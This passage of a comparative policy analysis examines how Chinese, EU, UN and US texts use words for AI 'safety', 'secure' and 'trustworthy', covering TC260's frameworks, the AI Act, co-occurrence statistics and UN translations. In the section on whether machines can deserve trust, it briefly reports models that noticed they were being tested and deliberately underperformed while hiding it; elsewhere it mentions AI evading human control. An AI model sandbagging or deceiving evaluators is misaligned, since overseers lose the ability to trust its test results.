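This is convincing evidence of what Chinese regulators require and how companies comply. It is weaker evidence of what the companies meant by the pledge. A company can use anquan to mean content control when it applies for a licence and something else when it promises research on robots. Colville also treats the standard's question bank as the red teaming that the companies had promised. Bit Wise, writing about the 2024 draft, points out that the question-bank tests don't require anyone to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer. A company that kept its promise would therefore have to do more than the draft required.

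Singer's evidence is limited in a different way, because the pledge is voluntary and shows what companies were willing to sign, not what they do. Concordia AI also notes that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis than the pledge does on defining thresholds for critical risks. Those thresholds arguably deal most directly with catastrophe, so the two texts differ on the point that matters most to the argument for convergence. The pledge shows that Chinese companies accept a broader idea of safety than the licensing tests use, but not that they give the additional dangers much weight.

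### The wider list in Framework 2.0

Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, since succeeded by 3.0, is better evidence of how much the Chinese idea of AI safety covers. TC260 released it in September 2025, after Colville's reply, and it covers nearly thirty risks. SESEC divides them into risks inherent in the technology, such as flawed algorithms, risks from its application, and "derivative" risks to society and the environment. The derivative risks include lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education. SESEC describes this class as new in version 2.0, but according to Geopolitechs, version 1.0 had all three classes. Version 1.0 did briefly mention effects on employment and education.

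*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) singles out the Framework's passages on catastrophic risks. One concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. To address the fear that extremists could get such knowledge from AI systems, the Framework suggests keeping sensitive data out of training. Another passage concerns loss of human control over AI itself, for which the Framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first.

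The English text of the Framework uses "loss of control" both for dangerous knowledge reaching the wrong people and for an AI system no longer doing what people want. A search for the phrase would therefore overstate how much the Framework has to do with runaway AI. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term (失控) for AI. It usually means the opposite of control, without specifying how much control a person must have lost.

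Loss of control was not an entirely new subject in 2025. Concordia AI describes a commentary in which a researcher at a government cybersecurity body drew attention to version 1.0's provisions on preventing loss of human control. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan of 24 current and future standards, including a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control. Concordia AI couldn't tell whether anyone was writing the guide.

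Sheehan and Singer's reading of the Framework is compatible with much of Colville's argument. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and that this is unlikely to change. They also argue that the new attention to weapons, open-source models and loss of control is a real attempt to prepare for large-scale dangers, not just diplomacy. Their evidence is that TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and that the first version had already led to domestic standards.

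Chinese experts probably mean what they wrote, since they were writing for other officials, but guidance to officials isn't a requirement for companies. In 2025, a developer could ignore the weapons passage without breaking any rule in the Framework, but could expect trouble with its licence if its chatbot failed the political questions.

Some Chinese uses of anquan are broader still. In a December 2024 essay that Concordia AI summarises, a research centre with close ties to the security authorities listed developing AI more slowly than other countries as a national security risk, alongside cyberattacks and deepfakes. Few English speakers would call slower development a safety problem, but it makes sense as a matter of national anquan. A Chinese text can therefore support faster AI development in the name of anquan.

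### Safety as product safety in the EU

The AI Act treats safety as one of several things to protect. Its first article provides for a high level of protection of "health, safety, fundamental rights", and the same three items recur throughout the law. Safety is therefore narrower than anquan in the Chinese standard, because the other terms in the list cover part of what anquan covers.

The EU AI Act takes much of its method from EU product law. Before selling a lift or a pacemaker, a manufacturer has to show that the product meets certain requirements. For riskier products, an independent organisation, called a notified body, has to check this. Under the 2024 text, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that needs such a check, or a safety component of one, such as software that decides when a lift should brake. Safety here has its ordinary meaning in product law, that a product should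 not injure people or damage property.

An AI system can also be high-risk because of its use. The Act lists uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. A bad decision in these areas can deprive people of a job or their liberty without physically injuring anyone, and the Act treats such harm mainly as a fundamental rights issue. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems, as Chinese developers do.

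If a program marks down job applications from women, EU lawyers will call it a threat to fundamental rights. The Chinese standard lists gender discrimination as one of its 31 anquan risks. Someone who compared only the passages on "safety" could wrongly conclude that China regulates discriminatory AI and the EU does not.

The Act comes closest to the international discussion of AI safety in its rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers must assess and reduce systemic risks. A recital gives examples of these risks, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Several of these risks were also in the clause that the Chinese drafters dropped in May 2024. The recital imposes no duties itself, but it helps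 readers interpret the articles that do.

The Act has no equivalent of the first class of the Chinese standard. The recital mentions false content and harm to democratic processes, but a duty to consider damage to elections is very different from a test for loyalty to socialist values.

### Measuring the words around "safety"

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) makes the same comparison statistically. It uses official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a window of 15 tokens (single words or fixed phrases such as "high risk") through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together.

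Common words often share a window by chance. To correct for this, Guo and Zhang used normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\dfrac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

*P(x)* is the share of all windows that contain the term *x*, and *P(x,y)* is the share that contain both terms. The numerator compares how often the terms appear together with how often they would by chance, and the denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1. Zero means the terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they only appear together.

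In the EU texts, 1,626 windows contain "safety", 975 contain "health", and 715 contain both. (The paper's EU and US tables print these counts under the wrong column headings.) Guo and Zhang give no total, but their score of 0.517 implies about 7,440 windows. By chance, about 213 windows would contain both words (1,626 × 975 ÷ 7,440). The actual count is 3.36 times that, and the base-2 logarithm of 3.36 is about 1.747. The shared windows make up 9.6% of the total, and the negative base-2 logarithm of that proportion is 3.379. Dividing 1.747 by 3.379 gives the score of 0.517.

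The same reasoning gives totals of about 2,010 windows for the US texts and 6,200 for the Chinese ones. Based on these totals, the table shows how often each term would appear near "safety" or anquan by chance.

| Texts | Neighbouring term | Windows with the term | Shared with "safety" or anquan | Expected by chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 975 | 715 | 213 | 0.517 |
| EU | security | 866 | 460 | 189 | 0.319 |
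| EU | fundamental rights | 1,559 | 568 | 341 | 0.199 |
| US | robustness | 15 | 14 | 2 | 0.383 |
| US | reliability | 15 | 12 | 2 | 0.342 |
| US | harm | 657 | 147 | 92 | 0.182 |
| China | stability (稳定) | 135 | 128 | 50 | 0.242 |
| China | rights and interests (权益) | 75 | 75 | 28 | 0.225 |
| China | society (社会) | 562 | 357 | 208 | 0.189 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that each government means something different by safety. The EU treats it as a property of products that do not damage people's health, and the United States treats it as technical performance. In China, they write, anquan is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order".

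### How much text is behind each score

The EU result is the best supported. The EU texts contain 154 mentions of "safety" and 83 of "health", and the link between the two words fits the wording of the AI Act. Part of the score reflects how often EU drafters repeat the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", but that repetition is reasonable evidence of how they use "safety".

The US result is much weaker. The US collection has only 26 mentions of "safety". If the window moves forward one token at a time, it passes over each word 15 times. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows, so each may well occur only once in the entire collection. The paper does not give the step size, but many of its counts are multiples of 15, as expected for rare words with a step of one. The claim that Americans treat safety as an engineering property could therefore rest on one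 list of adjectives in one document. "Harm", another neighbour of "safety", has 72 mentions, but it has a lower score and doesn't point to any particular idea of safety.

The Chinese texts mention anquan 196 times, which provides more data, but "stability" probably occurs only about nine times, and the word is ambiguous. The Chinese standard lists content that undermines social stability as a political risk, and it also requires "service stability", meaning backups and recovery plans that keep a service running. The Interim Measures likewise require providers to offer "safe, stable and continuous" services (安全、稳定、持续). A program that counts neighbouring words can't distinguish these two meanings. "Society", with 43 mentions, is better evidence that anquan extends to social effects, though it doesn't show that the word means social order.

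The scores also can't be compared across the three collections. Anquan is in 37% of the Chinese windows, so even a word that never appears without it gets a low score. "Rights and interests" appears in 75 windows, all of which contain anquan, but scores only 0.225. "Robustness" scores 0.383 in the US texts, based on what may be a single mention.

The windows may not be comparable either. The terms in the paper's US frequency table have about 1,930 mentions in total, nearly as many as there are windows. Because the window moves one token at a time, the number of windows is roughly the number of tokens, so the program had apparently removed almost all words not in the table. Fifteen of the remaining tokens would cover several sentences of the original text, rather than the single clause that Guo and Zhang intended. In the Chinese collection, the listed terms make up only about a third of the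 tokens.

Guo and Zhang also call anquan a "super-node" that holds the Chinese network together. They measure this by the share of other terms linked to it, which is 0.286, the same as for "safety" in both the EU and US networks. Anquan ranks first in China because the other Chinese terms have fewer links.

### Whether the three governments regulate different things

Guo and Zhang conclude from these results that the three governments use the same words for different things, which they call "structural incommensurability". In their reading, the EU means a product that needs a certificate, the United States means a system that needs to perform reliably, and China means a service that must not disturb social order. If they are right, governments that agree on "AI safety" have no shared object to coordinate on, and technical adjustments can't change that.

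Even with better data, word counts can only show which subjects drafters mention together, not whether two governments are worried about the same event. The rules and policy texts themselves overlap considerably.

| Danger | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps people make chemical or biological weapons | Framework 2.0 | Recital on systemic risks | Executive Order 14110 |
| AI escapes human control | Framework 2.0 | Recital on systemic risks | Executive Order 14110 |
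| AI discriminates against people | Generative AI standard, as anquan | AI Act, as a matter of fundamental rights | Executive Order 14110, as a matter of civil rights |
| AI produces politically forbidden content | Generative AI standard, first class | No equivalent | Not a safety matter |

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so the American entries need caution. The order is still a fair test of Guo and Zhang's claim because it is one of the texts they studied. It gave special attention to powerful models that could help non-experts make weapons, enable major cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. Framework 2.0 covers much the same dangers, and they are not obviously matters of robustness or reliability. The statistics don't show this overlap because drafters can discuss a danger at length without putting the word "safety" next to it.

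Regulators in China, the EU and the United States ask for different kinds of evidence, and a result that counts in one place may be worthless in another. If a Chinese developer shows that 90% of its chatbot's answers are free of the 31 risks, an EU notified body learns almost nothing about whether the same model could safely control a lift. An EU certificate would not show how the model handles the Chinese political questions either. But if the developer also tested whether the model helps people make nerve gas, regulators in Brussels, Washington and Beijing could all use the result, whatever term they use for the subject.

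## Reliable: the word that stands for "secure" in the UN's Chinese text

Kekao (可靠) is an everyday Chinese word for people and things, and it usually means "reliable". UN translators have also used it for "secure". In the Chinese version of General Assembly resolution 78/265, "safe, secure and trustworthy" became 安全、可靠和值得信赖, which most people would translate back as "safe, reliable and trustworthy".

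Engineers call a system reliable if it consistently does what it is supposed to do, which is roughly the ISO definition. A reliable system isn't necessarily secure. A cash machine can work perfectly for years while criminals use copied cards to empty other people's accounts. A secure system can also be unreliable, since a cash machine that is always out of order may be impossible to rob.

### Resolution 78/265 in English and Chinese

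The phrase 安全、可靠和值得信赖 appears 24 times in the UN General Assembly's Chinese version, including the title, and never varies. Elsewhere, the translators used 可靠 for "reliable" and 安全 for "security". The table compares the Chinese and English texts of the draft the General Assembly adopted.

| English | Place | Chinese | Form of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe, secure and trustworthy | Title and throughout | 安全、可靠和值得信赖 | Substitution: "secure" becomes the word for "reliable" |
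| human-centric, reliable, explainable | Definition clause | 以人为本、可靠、可解释 | Merger of "reliable" with "secure" |
| mechanisms for securing data | 6(e) | 确保数据安全机制 | Split: "secure" is 可靠, "securing" is 安全 |
| physical security, artificial intelligence systems security | 6(f) | 实体安全、人工智能系统安全 | Split: "secure" is 可靠, "security" is 安全 |
| reliable content authentication | 6(g) | 可靠的内容认证 | Merger of "reliable" with "secure" |
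| predictability, reliability | 6(k) | 可预测性、可靠性 | Merger of "reliability" with "secure" |
| online safety | 6(p) | 在线安全 | Merger of "safety" with the "security" of 6(f) |

All of this except the last row follows from using 可靠 for "secure". 可靠 appears 27 times in the Chinese version, 24 times for "secure" and three times for "reliable" or "reliability", and Chinese readers cannot tell which English word it stands for.

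The oddest result is in the definition clause, where the Chinese literally says that safe, reliable and trustworthy AI systems must be reliable. The English is more informative, because a secure system might not be reliable. In the English, safe, secure and trustworthy systems are also human-centric, reliable, explainable and so on by definition, while the Chinese says they must (必须) have these qualities.

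Translating "secure" as 可靠 ("reliable") is clumsy, but Chinese readers don't lose much. The phrase still covers security, because 安全 means both safety and security. The Chinese adds the idea of reliability, which the English definition also includes. 安全 is also the word used for "security" in paragraph 6(f), which encourages states to strengthen investment in safeguards, including the security of AI systems. In both languages, the preamble warns of accidents and of threats from malicious actors, so Chinese readers still get the engineer's distinction between safety and security, though not from the adjectives. The two versions of paragraph 2 call for different things, but not because of 可靠.

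### Why the translators chose kekao

The most likely explanation is that the translators had already used 安全 for "safe" and needed another word for "secure". A UN policy brief of May 2023 supports this. Its English title describes an "open, free and secure" digital future, without "safe", and its Chinese title uses 安全 for "secure": *全球数字契约——为所有人创造开放、自由、安全的数字未来* (United Nations, 2023).

The translators could have used 安全 for both "safe" and "secure", but the Chinese title would then have listed two qualities where the English lists three, and somebody would probably have noticed the mismatch. They could also have chosen a different adjective. The Chinese version of the General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI, *军事领域的人工智能及其对国际和平与安全的影响* (UN General Assembly, 2024), uses 安全、有保障和值得信赖 for "safe, secure and trustworthy". The middle term, 有保障, means "assured" or "having a guarantee".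 It is rather vague, but it isn't the normal word for some other quality that AI systems should have.

The December resolution and resolution 78/265 use the same three adjectives in English. But the December resolution leaves out civilian AI, so someone who compared the two in Chinese could conclude that the UN wants civilian AI to be reliable and military AI to come with guarantees.

Kekao has the advantage of sounding natural here, because 安全可靠 is a stock pair in Chinese that a manufacturer might print in a brochure for lifts or gas boilers. This may have helped the translators settle on it. The Chinese version of the draft already had the phrase before the vote. Later texts have to repeat it whenever they cite the resolution by title, as a 2024 draft resolution on AI capacity-building does (*加强人工智能能力建设方面的国际合作*, UN General Assembly, 2024).

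### The Global Digital Compact

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on the internet, data and AI, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The English text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, uses "secure" or "securely" more than two dozen times. The Chinese text, in *未来契约、全球数字契约与子孙后代问题宣言* (United Nations, 2024), uses 可靠 ("reliable") every time. As in the resolution, the noun and the verb are not translated as 可靠: "data privacy and security" is 数据隐私和安全, and "securing data" is 保障数据安全.

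In most of these cases "safe" appears next to "secure", so the translators again needed two adjectives. In four cases the two words don't appear together, but the translators still wrote 可靠.

| English | Chinese | Literal back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| meaningfully and securely use the Internet | 有意义和可靠地使用互联网 | meaningfully and reliably use the internet |
| inclusive, secure and user-centred digital public services | 包容、可靠和以用户为中心的数字公共服务 | inclusive, reliable and user-centred digital public services |
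| interoperable, stable and secure | 可互操作、稳定和可靠 | interoperable, stable and reliable |
| secure and trusted cross-border data flows | 可靠和可信的跨境数据流动 | reliable and trusted cross-border data flows |

The translators were probably following a rule for the whole document by this point, but their consistency loses some of the meaning here. In the resolution, 安全 always appears beside 可靠 and conveys security. In the last two phrases in the table, no word there does. An internet can be stable and reliable, in the sense that it doesn't go down, while a spy reads everyone's messages. Data can also arrive reliably in another country after somebody has copied them on the way. Less is lost in the first two phrases, because 安全 comes later in the same sentences.

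The Chinese text of the Compact's passage on AI uses 可靠 for both "reliability" and "secure". One paragraph calls for technical standards that uphold "safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights", and the next promises to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. In Chinese, both lists begin with 安全 and 可靠, except that the first adds the noun ending 性, so Chinese readers see the same two qualities in each.

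One translation of "safety" in the Compact may matter more in practice. Under the heading "Digital trust and safety", which covers problems such as cyberbullying and the sexual exploitation of children, governments promise regular collaboration between "national online safety institutions". The Chinese text uses 国家网络安全机构, which most readers will understand as national cybersecurity agencies. The translators used a clearer term, 在线安全, for "online safety" elsewhere under the same heading. A government that relied on the Chinese sentence could easily send cybersecurity officials to a meeting meant for online safety officials.

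### Translating the phrase back into English

An analyst who has only the Chinese version of resolution 78/265 might translate the phrase as "safe, reliable and trustworthy". The first two adjectives match the Chinese leadership's formula, "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), in the same order. The analyst might conclude that Chinese diplomats got Beijing's vocabulary into an American-led resolution, or that the two governments had agreed on two of the three qualities.

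Neither conclusion would be justified. China is not listed as a sponsor of the draft, and the match probably arose because UN translators needed a second adjective and picked a common one. Officials in Beijing will still find the resolution's opening words very familiar, which may affect how it sounds to them.

Comparing official English texts can also mislead. The resolution and China's 2023 Initiative both use "secure" in English, but their Chinese texts use different words for it.

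| Chinese | Resolution 78/265 | Initiative (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 | safe | secure |
| 可靠 | secure | reliable |

Both texts cover security, since 安全 is in both Chinese versions, but it is a coincidence that both English versions use the word "secure".

### How kekao became "secure" again

China's 2025 Action Plan reuses the UN's Chinese wording. The Compact's goal is a digital future that is 包容、开放、可持续、公平、安全和可靠. The Chinese text of the plan, as published by Huanqiu, mentions the Compact in its opening paragraph and then repeats these six adjectives in the same order. It changes only "digital" to "digital and intelligent".

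The plan's official English translation, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has "inclusive, open, sustainable, fair, safe, and secure", which is the Compact's English list. The translators evidently looked up the original instead of translating 可靠 afresh. That was the right way to handle a borrowed phrase, but the same sentence also translates 可靠性 as "reliability" a few words earlier, in the list 安全性、可靠性、可控性和公平性.

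In point 5 of the plan, the translators went back to the usual equivalents. The Chinese text calls for 安全、可靠 open-source platforms, and the English has "secure, reliable". "Secure" therefore translates 可靠 in the opening paragraph and 安全 in point 5. The Compact uses the same two Chinese adjectives in a very similar phrase about open-source software, but its English version has "safe and secure". If the plan's drafters borrowed that phrase too, the translators didn't recognize it.

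The Spanish version that the United Nations circulated again merges "safe" and "secure". The future is *justo y seguro* ("fair and safe" or "fair and secure"), with one adjective for the English "safe, and secure", while the open-source platforms are *seguras y fiables* ("secure and reliable"). This also suggests that the Spanish translators worked from the English, although the annex with the plan gives both Chinese and English as the original. The Chinese uses the same two adjectives for the future and the platforms, so a translator working from it would have had little reason to drop one for the future and keep both for the platforms.

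### Whether anyone reads the adjectives one by one

"Safe, secure and trustworthy" is largely a fixed formula. Mishra's report for UN News puts the phrase in quotation marks, as one would a slogan. The resolution defines the three adjectives together, and by the twentieth repetition few delegates were probably considering "secure" separately. It would be unreasonable to accuse Chinese-speaking governments of having agreed to reliable AI while everyone else agreed to secure AI.

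The objection is weaker for the Compact, because a commitment to help people "securely use the Internet" isn't a slogan. Readers have to understand "securely" to know what the commitment requires.

Researchers also analyze the words in a formula separately, whatever diplomats intended. AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), for instance, is a plain-text copy of the English resolution in a database of AI policy documents, and anyone can search it for a single word. Studies that count which terms appear near "safety" likewise count each adjective separately. A researcher who searched the Chinese version for 可靠 to measure how much the resolution discusses reliability would get 27 results, only three of which are about reliability in the English.

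## Trustworthy: a legal aim in the EU, a technical and political term in China

"Trustworthy", in the UN's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", implies a relationship in which somebody trusts a person or thing, usually for a reason. A patient may trust a surgeon because of a diploma, a friend's recommendation or a low death rate, but only the death rate is good evidence of how well the surgeon operates.

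Policy texts that call for trustworthy AI often leave out who should trust it and on what grounds. In the EU, trustworthy AI is the aim of a law. In China, the usual equivalent of "trustworthy" is kexin (可信), which engineers used in computer security long before politicians applied it to AI.

### From ethics guidelines to market rules

The EU's use of the term goes back to a group of 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed in 2018. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) call AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. "Robust" is there because a well-meant system can still do harm by accident. The experts left the law to others and wrote about ethics and robustness, for which they set seven requirements:

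- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

These requirements were voluntary. Developers used a checklist to assess their own systems, and a company could still sell a system it had rated poorly. The experts wanted people to trust the developers and their working methods as well as the technology, but gave the public no way to check any of them.

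In its white paper of February 2020, the Commission gave trust an economic purpose. It argued that a lack of trust was holding back the use of AI, so the EU should make sellers of risky systems prove before a sale that the systems met certain requirements. The Commission proposed the AI Act along these lines in April 2021.

Article 1 of the Act keeps the economic reasoning, since one of the Act's aims is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Article 3 defines dozens of terms, but not "trustworthy". The recitals come closest to explaining it. One says that high-risk systems should undergo a conformity assessment before they reach the market, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish law firm's commentary, points out that recital 7 expressly recognises the experts' work. Recital 27, however,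 calls their seven principles non-binding. The binding tests are the Act's own requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. A provider that meets them can put the CE marking, which is also used on toys and kettles, on its system.

"Trustworthy" thus came to describe systems that may enter the market. Buyers and anyone the system affects are supposed to trust it, but they will see little of the evidence. The provider keeps the technical file and must show it to the authorities on request. A job applicant whom the system rejects will see at most the marking and perhaps an entry in a public database.

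### Trust and acceptable risk

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Act bans some uses of AI because their risks are unacceptable. It allows high-risk systems if the provider has reduced the risks enough to judge the remainder acceptable, as Article 9 requires. The EU then expects the public to trust the systems it allows. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, they call this idea of trust simplistic and doubt that the EU can engineer trust this way. People could trust bad systems or distrust good ones.

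If a welfare office buys a fraud-detection program that wrongly accuses one claimant in a thousand, the provider and the office may both judge that risk acceptable, although it is the claimants who bear it. Whether a claimant trusts the program probably depends less on its error rate than on how the office treated her last year and whether anybody answers the phone when the program gets it wrong.

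A defender of the Act could answer that legislators can't regulate feelings, so they regulate the qualities that would justify trust. People drink milk without inspecting the dairy because they assume somebody else has. This answer works well for milk, since nearly everyone agrees on what counts as contamination, but it is weaker for the welfare program, where claimants and officials may disagree about how many false accusations are too many. The objection therefore counts mainly against the Commission's promise that rules will produce trust. Rules that prevent false accusations could still be worth having, even if claimants remain suspicious.

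### Whether a machine can deserve trust

Some critics consider the phrase "trustworthy AI" a mistake. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, wrote when the guidelines came out that only humans can be trustworthy and that "trustworthy AI" was a marketing story. His argument relies on the distinction between trust and reliance that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). On Baier's account, a person who trusts someone counts on their goodwill and can therefore be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk, only relied on him, so he would not have betrayed them if he had slept in one day.

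Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that AI systems have no goodwill and can't be held responsible, so people can rely on them but not trust them. Ryan also warns that when a company calls its product trustworthy, it may draw attention away from the people who built the product and should answer for it.

The guidelines partly concede the point in their glossary, which accepts that people don't usually ascribe trust to machines and extends the term to everyone involved in a system's life cycle. On this reading, "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for a trustworthy company with a reliable product. C. Thi Nguyen goes further in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), arguing that people can trust objects. A climber trusts a rope when she stops thinking about whether it will hold, and this kind of trust doesn't depend on goodwill.

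Recent AI systems also make the comparison with ropes and clocks less apt. Version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework describes reports of models that noticed they were being tested, deliberately did worse and disguised this to get a better evaluation. A rope behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Anyone who relies on such a model's test results has to ask whether the model does too, which is a question people normally ask about other people. Ryan could still refuse to call this trust, because it doesn't give the model goodwill. But good test results no longer justify even reliance in the way they do for a rope.

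### Kexin in computer security

Chinese engineers have long used kexin in the term 可信计算, "trusted computing", a method for checking that nobody has tampered with a computer's software. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium whose founders included Intel, Microsoft and IBM, developed the best-known version. In this field, a "trusted" machine is one that behaves as expected.

The method relies on a small chip that an attacker can't easily alter. When the computer starts, each program takes a fingerprint of the next one before running it, and the chip adds the fingerprint to a running record:

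$$r_{\text{new}} = H\big(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(s)\big)$$

Here *s* is the program about to run, *H* is a hash function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and ∥ joins two values end to end. The chip computes each new record from the old one, *r*, so a change to any program changes every later record. Another computer can request a signed copy of the final record from the chip and compare it with the expected value.

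Trust has an unusually clear meaning in trusted computing. One computer trusts that another is running the expected software, based on a number that the other computer reports. The number doesn't show whether the software is any good. A machine will pass the check even if it runs an employer's program for reading workers' messages, as long as that program is on the list of expected software.

China developed its own chip standard in the 2000s that used Chinese cryptography. By then, Chinese specialists had reason to ask whether they could trust both the software running on the chips and the foreign companies that made them.

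Article 16 of the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 uses kexin more broadly, requiring the central and provincial governments to promote 安全可信 ("secure and trustworthy") network products and services. The law doesn't define the phrase, which is close to "secure and controllable" in China's procurement rules. Here it is largely the state that needs to trust, and it needs to trust suppliers as well as products. Other articles require evidence for this trust, through certification or testing of important network equipment and government review of critical infrastructure purchases that may affect national security. A fingerprint of the software would not be enough for such a review, because a foreign supplier might deliver exactly the software it promised and later stop sending updates.

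The pair 安全可信 has since spread to AI. In 2024, an electronics industry federation issued *Guidelines on security and trustworthy management of artificial intelligence integrated applications*. The English title joins the noun "security" to the adjective "trustworthy", probably because 安全 can be either a noun or an adjective and the translator picked the wrong one.

### CAICT and trustworthy AI

China's *Governance Principles for the New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written by a national expert committee, appeared on 17 June, ten weeks after the EU guidelines. Its headline word was "responsible" (负责任). It lists eight principles, including fairness, privacy and shared responsibility, but trustworthiness is not one of them. Trustworthiness appears only under the principle of being "safe and controllable", as something AI systems should gradually achieve.

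The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy under the industry ministry, did more to establish kexin as a term for AI. In July 2021, CAICT and a research arm of the online retailer JD.com published a white paper on trustworthy AI (可信人工智能). The paper credits the computer scientist He Jifeng with introducing the idea in China in 2017, so the Chinese term is older than the EU guidelines. It describes trustworthy AI as a way to put ethical requirements into engineering practice and lists five features: reliability and controllability, transparency and explainability, data protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusion.

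Most items on CAICT's list have an obvious counterpart in the EU's seven requirements. The main differences are that only CAICT's list includes controllability and only the EU's includes environmental well-being.

CAICT was concerned with whether ordinary customers could trust AI. Wang's (2023) presentation to an international audience, *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, began with reasons people had for distrusting it. Researchers had reportedly unlocked 19 mobile phones with specially made glasses that fooled the face recognition. Chatbots were revealing personal information, and "algorithmic black boxes" obstructed users' right to know. The evidence for trustworthiness in this sense comes mainly from tests, since CAICT also evaluates companies' AI products. The same Chinese adjective is used when a government decides whether to trust a foreign supplier, which is a very different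 judgment.

"Responsible" stayed in use alongside *kexin*. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, builds on the 2021 white paper but is subtitled "Developing Responsible AI".

President Xi gave kexin more political weight in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference that AI should become humanity's 可信工具, a "trustworthy tool" or "trusted tool". Two days later, Xinhua explained in a commentary that kexin means ensuring that AI is 安全、可靠、可控, or "safe, reliable and controllable". This is the leadership's usual formula, so the new adjective adds no new requirement, but the definition does show that control is part of what Chinese officials mean by trustworthy AI. The word "tool" also suggests control, because a good tool does not act on its own.

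### The trustworthiness principle in Framework 2.0

Version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework had four principles, none about trustworthiness. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* summarises that version as promoting a people-centred approach and cooperation among stakeholders. Version 2.0 added a fifth principle in September 2025, and version 3.0 keeps it under the Chinese heading 可信应用、防范失控, which TC260 officially translates as "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control".

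The Chinese text puts two four-character phrases side by side, without the "ensuring" or the "and", so it is unclear whether preventing loss of control is what makes AI trustworthy or a separate aim. Chinese experts have mostly treated the two as one. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing explained the principle as keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable and guarding against runaway risks to human survival. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, saw a "major leap" in the core objective, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong also wrote that version 2.0 responded to international "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI", so the resemblance to the EU's term is at least partly deliberate.

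The text under the heading in version 3.0 follows Xi's speech of two months earlier. TC260 repeated his call for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and his demand that AI always remain under human control, in almost exactly the words Xinhua quotes. TC260 also singled out AI agents whose behaviour gets out of control. It used kexin once, in the aim of promoting "trustworthy application" of AI worldwide, and did not say who is to trust the application.

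Framework 2.0 also introduced an annex, titled 可信人工智能基本准则 in version 3.0 and translated there as "Fundamental principles for trustworthy AI". The translators used "principles" both for 准则 in this title and for 原则 in the title of the section with the five principles. The two Chinese words are close in meaning, but 准则 suggests a norm to measure conduct against. A common Chinese title of the EU's Ethics Guidelines also uses 准则 for "Guidelines", so Chinese readers can notice a similarity that is lost in the English.

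The annex begins with human control. In the English wording that Sheehan and Singer quote, developers should establish "a human control system" at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Jiang reports that the annex also requires value alignment, meaning that AI systems should act according to human values.

The table lists these two annex items beside the EU's seven requirements. For the other requirements, it gives the closest passage in the main text of version 3.0. The middle column shows where the AI Act covers the same subject.

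| EU requirement | AI Act | TC260's Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, for high-risk systems | Annex: human control at critical stages, with humans making the final decision |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Weak robustness (鲁棒性不强) is one of the algorithm risks |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 on data; privacy mostly in other EU law | Data risks include leaks and unlawful collection of personal information |
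| Transparency | Articles 13 and 50 | Poor explainability is a risk; "transparent" is part of the overall aim |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, on checking data for bias | Bias and discrimination are algorithm risks |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mainly voluntary codes under Article 95 | Effects on social structure and the natural environment are derivative risks |
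| Accountability | Duties of providers and deployers, including record-keeping | Principle 1.3: separate responsibilities for developers, service providers and users |
| No item of this name | Alignment with human intent, in a recital on systemic risks | Annex: value alignment |

The two lists cover many of the same problems, more than the different histories of "trustworthy" and kexin would suggest. TC260's Framework covers society and the environment at least as directly as the binding part of the Act does, though the Framework is only guidance.

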